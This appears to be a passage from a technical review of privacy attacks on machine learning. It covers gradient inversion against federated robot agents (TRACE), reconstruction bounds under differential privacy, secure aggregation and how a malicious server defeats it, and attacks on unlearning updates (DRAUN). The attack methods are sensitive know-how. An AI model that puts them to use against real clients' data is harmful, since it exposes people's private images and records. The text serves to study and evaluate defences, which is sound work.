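| TRACE | 18.8 dB | 0.36 | 100% | 4.5 ms |

The first two attacks search for each picture separately. *Learning to Invert*, like TRACE, trains a network in advance, but it treats each gradient on its own. The results for A2C agents were similar.

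An attacker who matches gradients needs to know the loss that the client was minimizing, but in actor-critic training this loss depends on an advantage and a return that the client keeps private. Bhujel and colleagues used a simplified loss with fixed weights instead, so even the real image might not have produced the gradient that the searches were trying to match.

The low action accuracy of *Inverting Gradients* also suggests that the attack was poorly adapted to agents. It was used to infer the action from the gradient, which the rule described above would have done correctly. A rule designed for classifiers can fail whenever the advantage is negative. Li and colleagues had already reached 21 decibels with a search designed for agents, although on an untrained network. The comparison therefore shows that attacks on classifiers work badly on agents without proper changes, but it doesn't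 rule out gradient matching.

The attack by Bhujel and colleagues can recover the broad layout of a room but misses much of the detail. Its PSNR of 18.8 decibels means a typical error of about 11% of the brightness range, and its LPIPS of 0.36 is well above the 0.1 at which Du and colleagues consider an image unrecognisable. For pictures, these results don't support the paper's conclusion that receiving an agent's gradients is "nearly equivalent to receiving the raw sensor stream".

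The actions may reveal more, because an attacker who has the whole sequence can retrace most of the robot's route, apart from any moves that an obstacle blocked. Even when the attack used only the gradients of the last layers, it got 99.6% of the actions right, while the PSNR fell to 14.1 decibels.

### How much does the sequence help?

Bhujel and colleagues tested how much context helps by training smaller versions of the attack on sequences of different lengths. The table gives the PSNR in decibels.

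| Steps in the sequence | PPO | A2C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9 | 15.5 |
| 8 | 18.7 | 18.6 |
| 16 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| 32 | 19.6 | 18.8 |
| 64 | 20.3 | 18.3 |

Most of the improvement came within the first eight steps. With only one step, TRACE did worse than *Learning to Invert*, so its advantage doesn't come from a better way of reading individual gradients.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context. The one-step and eight-step versions each made 50 passes over roughly 130,000 sequences, so the eight-step version processed about 51 million pictures in training and the one-step version about 7 million. Some of the gain may come from the extra training. Bhujel and colleagues also prove that earlier gradients can't make the best possible reconstruction worse, but the proof doesn't show how much they help. In a fairer test, both versions would get the same amount of training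 and differ only in context.

### Knowledge of similar rooms

TRACE needs many example trajectories from similar tasks. It reached 16.3 decibels with about 4,800 training sequences and 18.7 decibels with about 47,300. It identified every action in both cases.

Fine-tuning on half of the trajectories from the target rooms helped much more, and the attack reached 23.8 decibels and an LPIPS of 0.16. An attacker would rarely have such data for a private home, but might have it for a chain of hotels or shops with nearly identical interiors.

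All the rooms came from one simulator, and Bhujel and colleagues didn't test the attack on real homes. They tested other kinds of agent, training a new attack for each. TRACE identified at least 97% of the actions for every agent, including 99.5% for one with ten possible actions. The quality of the reconstructed pictures varied more, from 14.0 decibels for a small vision transformer to 22.4 for a large network with skip connections.

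The attack network has about 2.3 billion weights, compared with 936,102 for the standard agent it targets. Training it took nearly 11 hours on six high-end graphics processors, but each new reconstruction after that takes very little computation.

### Averaging over steps

TRACE's most restrictive assumption is that the client sends a separate gradient for every step, in order. Real clients have good reason to combine many steps before sending anything, because sending every gradient would use a lot of bandwidth. At four bytes per number, one gradient from the standard agent takes up about 3.7 megabytes, while the uncompressed picture that produced it takes up about 21 kilobytes.

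Bhujel and colleagues therefore averaged the gradients of four or eight consecutive steps. The attacker then tried to recover only the last picture in each group and the share of steps that used each action. They scored the predicted shares by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and predicted shares, so lower is better.

| Steps averaged | Attack | PSNR | Distance for the actions |
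|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Trained on single steps | 17.9 dB | 0.576 |
| 4 | Then fine-tuned on averages | 18.0 dB | 0.457 |
| 4 | Trained only on averages | 17.0 dB | 0.296 |
| 4 | Guessing equal shares | – | 0.428 |
| 8 | Trained only on averages | 16.0 dB | 0.268 |
| 8 | Guessing equal shares | – | 0.304 |

Averaging gradients made it harder to recover actions, much more so than pictures. The original attack, which had identified nearly every action from separate gradients, now did worse than ignoring the gradients and assuming that every action was equally common. An attack trained on averaged gradients beat that guess by only about 12% for groups of eight, and it couldn't recover the order of the robot's actions.

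The pictures probably survived averaging because consecutive views of the same room are so similar, so the average still contains much of what the last picture shows. Averaging an ordinary batch of photographs mixes unrelated scenes.

This test still keeps the groups in order and computes every gradient at the same weights. PPO normally shuffles the steps into batches and passes over them several times, changing the weights as it goes. Nobody has shown that TRACE works on such updates, and shuffling would remove the context it depends on.

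### Each attack against defences

Li and colleagues didn't test defences. Bhujel and colleagues tried several, with these results for PPO:

| Change to the gradients | PSNR | Correct actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 dB | 99.9% |
| Keep only the largest 10% of entries | 18.8 dB | 99.9% |
| Round to 4 bits | 12.4 dB | 37.9% |
| Add noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 | 18.1 dB | 94.9% |
| Add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 | 14.2 dB | 59.9% |
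| Differentially private training, epsilon of 5 | 12.1 dB | 21.4% |

Removing 90% of the entries or rounding to 8 bits made almost no difference. Differentially private training reduced the attack to guessing the actions. The remaining 12 decibels may be roughly what the attack network achieves by generating a typical room.

These results probably overstate the protection. The attack network was trained only on clean gradients, whereas a real attacker who knew about the defence could train on protected ones. Action accuracy fell only from 21.4% at an epsilon of 10 to 17.6% at an epsilon of 1, a far stricter setting, which also suggests that the results overstate the protection. Any protected gradient may have been too different from the training gradients for the network to interpret.

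Bhujel and colleagues didn't measure how well the robots navigated under these defences. The 2025 study of whole transitions did measure the cost, by adding noise to the gradients of three simulated robots. For Hopper, the results were:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Correct actions | Reward earned by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 81% | 95.5 |
| 0.01 | 78% | 90.5 |
| 0.03 | 63% | 73.5 |
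| 0.1 | 10% | 35.0 |
| 0.3 | 2% | 20.3 |

Noise strong enough to stop the attack also reduced the agent's reward by more than 60%. The study calls this differential privacy but gives only the amount of noise, not a privacy budget, so it doesn't show what privacy guarantee the agents had. The noise levels also can't be compared directly with those for TRACE, because the effect of noise depends on the size of the gradients.

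Rounding to 8 bits hurt this attack much more than it hurt TRACE. Hopper's state error rose to 0.038, and its reward fell to 70.3. A search that matches exact values is probably more sensitive to rounding than a network trained on thousands of varied examples. Encrypting the gradients blocked the attack, since the server could add them but not read them. Encryption left Hopper's reward at 93.7, but it requires much more computation.

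## Which defences carry over from one setting to another?

Differential privacy is the only defence with a mathematical guarantee in every setting. It restricts the training algorithm, so the guarantee holds against any later attack, whether the result is a classifier, an image generator or a robot's policy. Under pure differential privacy, if two training sets differ in one unit of data, such as one record, any outcome of training is at most e^ε times as likely with one set as with the other.

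### From the definition to a limit on reconstruction

*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* derives a limit on reconstruction from this definition. The attacker knows the training algorithm, the finished weights and every training record except one. The argument has three steps:

1. If the developer had left the missing record out, the model would contain no information about it, and the attacker could do no better than the baseline success rate.
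2. For each possible record, some set of models would lead the attacker to a close enough guess. Adding the record to the training data makes that set at most e^ε times as likely.
3. Averaging over all possible records gives

P[success] ≤ e^ε × baseline

If the baseline success rate is 1 in 1,000 and epsilon is 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so no attack can succeed more than 0.74% of the time. With an epsilon of 8, e^ε is about 2,981 and the limit is almost 3, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

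A large epsilon can still protect data that is hard to guess. With a baseline of one in a million, an epsilon of 8 keeps the success rate below 0.3%. But the baseline depends on what the attacker wants. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* gives the example of a photograph of a car with a four-digit number plate. An attacker who only wants the plate has 10,000 possibilities, however many pixels the photograph has. An epsilon of 8 then allows a success rate of up to 30%.

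### Tighter limits for noisy gradient training

Developers usually make a neural network private with DP-SGD, a version of ordinary training that adds noise to the gradients. At each step, the program computes a separate gradient for every record in the batch and shortens any that is longer than a limit C. With a limit of 5, for example, the gradient (6, 8), which has length 10, becomes (3, 4). The program then adds up the gradients and adds random noise:

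g = Σᵢ clip(∇L(θ; xᵢ)) + noise with standard deviation σC

This gives a slightly weaker guarantee than pure differential privacy, with a small extra allowance δ.

*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* calculates the limit on reconstruction directly from the noise and the sampling rate, which makes it much tighter than a limit derived from a general privacy guarantee. It also describes an attack that nearly reaches the limit. The attacker sees every noisy gradient and has a shortlist of ten candidates for the missing record. After subtracting the gradients of the known records, the attacker checks which candidate's gradient is closest in direction to what remains.

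Two models with the same epsilon can carry quite different risks. In one test, epsilon was 4, training took 100 steps, and guessing would succeed 10% of the time. When each step used about 1% of the records, the attack succeeded about 15% of the time, and the limit on its success rate was about 20%. When each step used 99% of the records, the attack succeeded 32% of the time, and the limit was 35%.

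*Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) expresses the limit through membership inference. The attacker can't reconstruct the record more often than the best possible membership test would detect a real member, when the test's false-positive rate is set to the attacker's baseline success rate. The same limit applies to inferring a single hidden attribute.

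Their analysis of the 2020 US census shows how much the estimated privacy risk depends on the method of calculation. The published state-level data have an epsilon of 10.6. A standard analysis puts an attacker's maximum gain over the baseline at more than 99 percentage points, while the new one puts it at 52. For an attacker trying to infer a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, the gain is below 0.001 points.

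A tighter limit also lets developers add less noise for the same risk. Kulynych and colleagues reduced the noise by about 20%, which raised a GPT-2 model's accuracy at classifying text from 52% to 70%.

Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, derive a limit on the quality of a reconstruction rather than its chance of success. They measure quality by the ratio between the attacker's typical error and that of someone who ignores the model and always guesses the average image, so a ratio of 1 means the model didn't help. The limit depends on how much information noisy training can reveal about a record and how unpredictable such images already are.

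For a model trained on CelebA faces with an epsilon of 16, the ratio was at least 0.51, so even the best attack could improve on the average face by only about 5.8 decibels. The model was 96.1% accurate, one percentage point below a model trained without privacy. But the limit applies to the average over all faces, so an attacker might recover an unusual face more accurately.

How much accuracy a network loses depends heavily on the task. In the 2023 tests with CIFAR-10, a network reached 93.9% accuracy without privacy protection, 89.1% with an epsilon of 10 and only 61.9% with an epsilon of 1. The developers had already trained the network on public images and used the private ones only to adjust its last layer, which made the task easier.

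These limits cover every possible attack, including one designed with full knowledge of the defence. Most other defences have been tested only against particular attacks.

### What one unit of data covers

A differential privacy guarantee protects one unit of data, which the developer chooses. Kulynych and colleagues note that this unit should include all the data about one individual or secret, but that developers usually choose a single record.

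| Unit | What the guarantee hides | What it can leave exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Record | One photograph, document or row of a table | A person who appears in many records |
| Client | All the data on one phone or in one hospital | Facts that hold across many clients |
| Trajectory | One journey or course of treatment | The environment in which all the trajectories took place |
| Reward function | Small changes to the rewards | The layout of the environment, and the goal if the agent reaches it reliably |

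Under pure differential privacy, a guarantee of ε for one record weakens to kε for a group of k records. If a face classifier is trained on 20 photographs of each person with ε = 0.5 per photograph, the guarantee for each person is ε = 10. Attackers use model inversion to recover the features that those 20 photographs share, so the guarantee protects each photograph when it needs to protect the person. Similarly, if a private letter appears in 100 training documents, hiding the influence of any one document does little to hide the letter.

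It also matters who adds the noise. If clients send exact updates and the server adds noise after averaging them, the privacy guarantee protects the clients' data from people who see the finished model, but not from the server.

Trajectories raise the same problem in reinforcement learning. A guarantee with an epsilon of 0.1 for each transition weakens to 100 for a trajectory of 1,000 transitions. Rio, Barlier and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore protect whole trajectories when an agent learns from stored data. They adapted a method that hides the contribution of a client in federated learning, treating each trajectory as a client:

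1. The program picks a random subset of the trajectories.
2. For each one, it trains a copy of a world model on that trajectory alone and limits the size of the resulting change.
3. It averages the changes, adds noise and updates the shared world model. It repeats these steps until the world model is ready.
4. It trains the agent entirely inside the finished world model, without using the trajectories again.

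The last step causes no further privacy loss, because anything computed only from a private model keeps that model's guarantee. Rio and colleagues tested the method on a swinging pendulum and on two tasks with a pole attached to a moving cart. They created 30,000 trajectories for the swing-up task because the existing benchmark had only 40. The table gives the average total reward, with epsilon in brackets.

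| Task | Standard method, no privacy | Weaker privacy | Stronger privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 796 | 817 (22.3) | 779 (5.1) |
| Balance the pole | 976 | 816 (85.0) | 758 (8.2) |
| Swing the pole up | 805 | 772 (94.2) | 698 (17.0) |

The agents stayed useful, but these privacy guarantees are weak. Even the strictest, with an epsilon of 5.1, would allow a membership test to be right about 99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Rio and colleagues argue that a real attacker would have to reconstruct a long trajectory from the policy alone, which is harder. That is reasonable for reconstruction, where a guess would almost never succeed, but the attacks that have worked on agents trained this way are membership tests. Rio and colleagues didn't run any attacks on their agents.

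Trajectory-level privacy also would not stop the attack by Pan and colleagues that recovered floor plans. If every trajectory comes from the same building, removing one hardly changes what the agent learns about the walls.

### Hiding scores

A company that runs a classifier can round its confidence scores or return only the top label. This defeated the black-box attack of 2015, which relied on small changes in the score, but later attacks work with labels alone. Rounding also doesn't protect against an attacker who has the model's weights.

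Hiding output probabilities carries over poorly to language models and reinforcement learning agents because their ordinary output also leaks information. A language model can reproduce a memorised passage even if the service hides all its token probabilities, as the extraction of whole books from commercial models showed. An agent has to act, so this defence can't hide its actions, and the floor-plan attack still classified about 90% of cells correctly using only the chosen actions.

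In federated learning, the server already has the weights, so the closest equivalent is to round the gradients. However, a defence that stops one attack may fail against another. Rounding defeated DAGER but not TIGER, which was designed to tolerate small errors. For robots, rounding to 8 bits barely affected TRACE.

### Removing duplicates and filtering outputs

Removing duplicates from a generator's training data is a sensible precaution that takes little compute and doesn't require adding noise, but it only reduces the leakage. In the CIFAR-10 test in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, it cut the number of reproduced images by less than a quarter.

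Removing duplicates from the training data helps much less in other settings. Inversion of a face classifier relies on features common to different photographs of a person, which aren't duplicates. In federated learning, a gradient can reveal a record that occurs only once, and clients can't easily find duplicates in one another's data without revealing something about it. The robot models that Peng and colleagues attacked were trained thousands of times on the same small set of demonstrations, and removing duplicates from the set would not change that.

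An output filter checks a generator's output before the user sees it. A simple one might block any text that shares 50 consecutive tokens with the training data. It would miss near-copies, such as the continuation of *The Great Gatsby* that differed slightly from the book. A filter that also blocks approximate matches catches more of these, but it also blocks famous quotations and standard legal wording. Filters could also help an attacker, because a service's refusal to repeat a passage the attacker has supplied suggests that the passage was in the training data.

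Filters work only while the company controls access, since anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without one. They are also of little use in most of the other settings. A classifier returns scores that don't resemble training records, and a filter on the finished model can't protect gradients that clients have already sent. A world model is an exception, because it generates video frames that a filter could compare with its training recordings.

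### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets a server add up its clients' updates without seeing any of them individually. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts.

Suppose three clients have the updates 3, 5 and 1. The first and second share the number 40, the first and third share 12, and the second and third share 7. They send:

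3 + 40 + 12 = 55
5 − 40 + 7 = −28
1 − 12 − 7 = −18

The server can't learn anything useful from any single masked number, but the masked numbers add up to 9, the same total as the original updates. In practice, each update is a long list of numbers, and the clients mask every entry.

Secure aggregation doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, because the secret numbers added to the clients' updates cancel exactly in the total. It also makes gradient inversion harder, since the attacker has to separate the records of all the clients at once. But it hides only which client each contribution came from, so it doesn't help if the total reveals a record, as in the attack by Diana and colleagues on a large table.

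A malicious server can also keep the clients' contributions separate under secure aggregation. Gong and colleagues adapted their attack, ARES, to do this with a technique from an earlier attack, LOKI. The server sends each client a version of the model in which only a few convolutional filters work and the rest are set to zero. Each client has different working filters, so its gradients fill a separate part of the total. The recovered images had an average PSNR of 53.7 decibels with ten clients and 320 images in total, and 51.9 decibels with 640 images.

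This version of the attack depends on sending different models to different clients. Before training, clients could detect it by comparing short digital fingerprints of the models they received. That check wouldn't reveal a malicious model sent to every client.

Secure aggregation has no equivalent for a model trained by one company on its own data. Even in federated learning, it protects only the updates that clients send. It does not change the finished model, so a language model can still reproduce a client's text and an agent can still reveal its training environment. Protecting both the updates and the finished model requires combining secure aggregation with differential privacy.

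### Varied training data

Training an agent in many different environments should make it harder to infer any one of them, because the agent has to learn to navigate instead of memorising a route. Pan and colleagues expected this but didn't test it. Variety wouldn't hide a feature that all the environments share, such as the strength of the robot's motors.

Training a robot in many rooms also wouldn't protect the gradients, because a gradient computed from its camera images still depends on the room in those images.

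The nearest equivalent for images is data augmentation, in which clients crop, rotate or otherwise alter their pictures before training. Gong and colleagues tested ARES against ATS, a method that chooses alterations to frustrate reconstruction. With batches of 32 CIFAR-10 images, ARES recovered the altered pictures with an average PSNR of 86.8 decibels. Altered pictures offer little privacy if they still show a recognisable face. ATS was designed to break the assumptions about natural images that older attacks relied on, but ARES gets most of its information from the gradient.

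### Cheaper ways to disguise a gradient

Gong and colleagues also tested differentially private noise. With an epsilon of 10, ARES still recovered ImageNet pictures at about 20 decibels, a typical error of 10% of the brightness range. Smaller epsilons gave more protection but sharply reduced training accuracy.

Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, explain one reason DP-SGD makes models perform worse. The amount of noise depends on the clipping limit C, not on the size of the current gradient. As the model improves, its gradients shrink but the noise does not, so with a fixed learning rate the model never quite settles at the best solution.

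Their alternative, NODE, adds noise only at right angles to the gradient. For example, if the gradient is (3, 4), the noise could be (−8, 6), which is at right angles to it because 3 × (−8) + 4 × 6 = 0. The client then sends (−5, 10), which looks very different from (3, 4) but still contains the whole original step towards a lower error. The noise also shrinks as the gradient does. Ren and Zhang report that NODE balances privacy and accuracy better than existing defences on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and chest X-rays.

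However, their general safety argument concerns an attacker who looks for data that reproduce the disguised gradient exactly. An attacker who knows about the defence could instead test a shortlist of possible records. Suppose one of them would give the gradient (5, 0). To turn that into (−5, 10), the client would have had to add (−10, 10), which isn't at right angles to (5, 0), so the attacker can rule out that record and keep the one that gives (3, 4). With a real batch, the attacker would also need to know the other records, as the attacker in the definition of differential privacy does. NODE may therefore work against ordinary gradient matching without giving the kind of guarantee that DP-SGD does. Ren and Zhang note that many gradient defences do poorly against attacks adapted to them.

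### Deleting data can expose it

People may have a legal right to have their data deleted and its influence on a trained model removed. Retraining from scratch takes a lot of compute, so researchers have developed unlearning methods that try to remove the influence of particular records. In federated learning, the client has to do this itself because only the client has the data. It computes an update that makes the model worse on the deleted records and sends that update to the server.

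That update depends heavily on the records that somebody wanted to remove. Lamri, Alam and colleagues (2025), in *DRAUN*, showed that an honest-but-curious server can reconstruct images from the update. The server knows the labels and the number of deleted images, but not which unlearning method the client used.

Ordinary gradient inversion fails against some of these methods because the client also trains on the data it keeps. Suppose the deleted image has the gradient (3, 1) and the retained data have the gradient (1, 2). The combined gradient is (1, 2) − (3, 1) = (−2, 1). An attacker who assumes that the client only reversed its training on the deleted image will search for an image with the gradient (2, −1) instead of (3, 1).

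DRAUN searches for two sets of images at once, one representing the deleted data and the other the retained data. At each step, it simulates both kinds of unlearning and uses whichever matches the client's update more closely.

Lamri and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, with one deleted image at a time. Both DRAUN and an earlier attack reached 25 to 27 decibels against two methods that only reverse the training. When the methods also trained on the retained data, DRAUN still reached about 21 decibels, but the earlier attack reached only about 5. The reconstructions got worse when the client deleted more images, took more training steps or used a deeper network. But a person who asks for a deletion may well have only a few records, which is the easiest case for the attacker.

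Adding noise to the update or removing its smallest entries made the images harder to recover. Lamri and colleagues describe this effect as significant in the main text but only moderate in the appendix. Both defences also caused a large drop in accuracy on the retained and deleted data, and the researchers consider them unsuitable for practical use.

Secure aggregation could hide a deletion among other clients' updates if the server sends every client the same model. Differential privacy could reduce the need for a deletion update because it limits how much any one record can influence the model. Relying on that limit may or may not satisfy a legal duty to delete the data.
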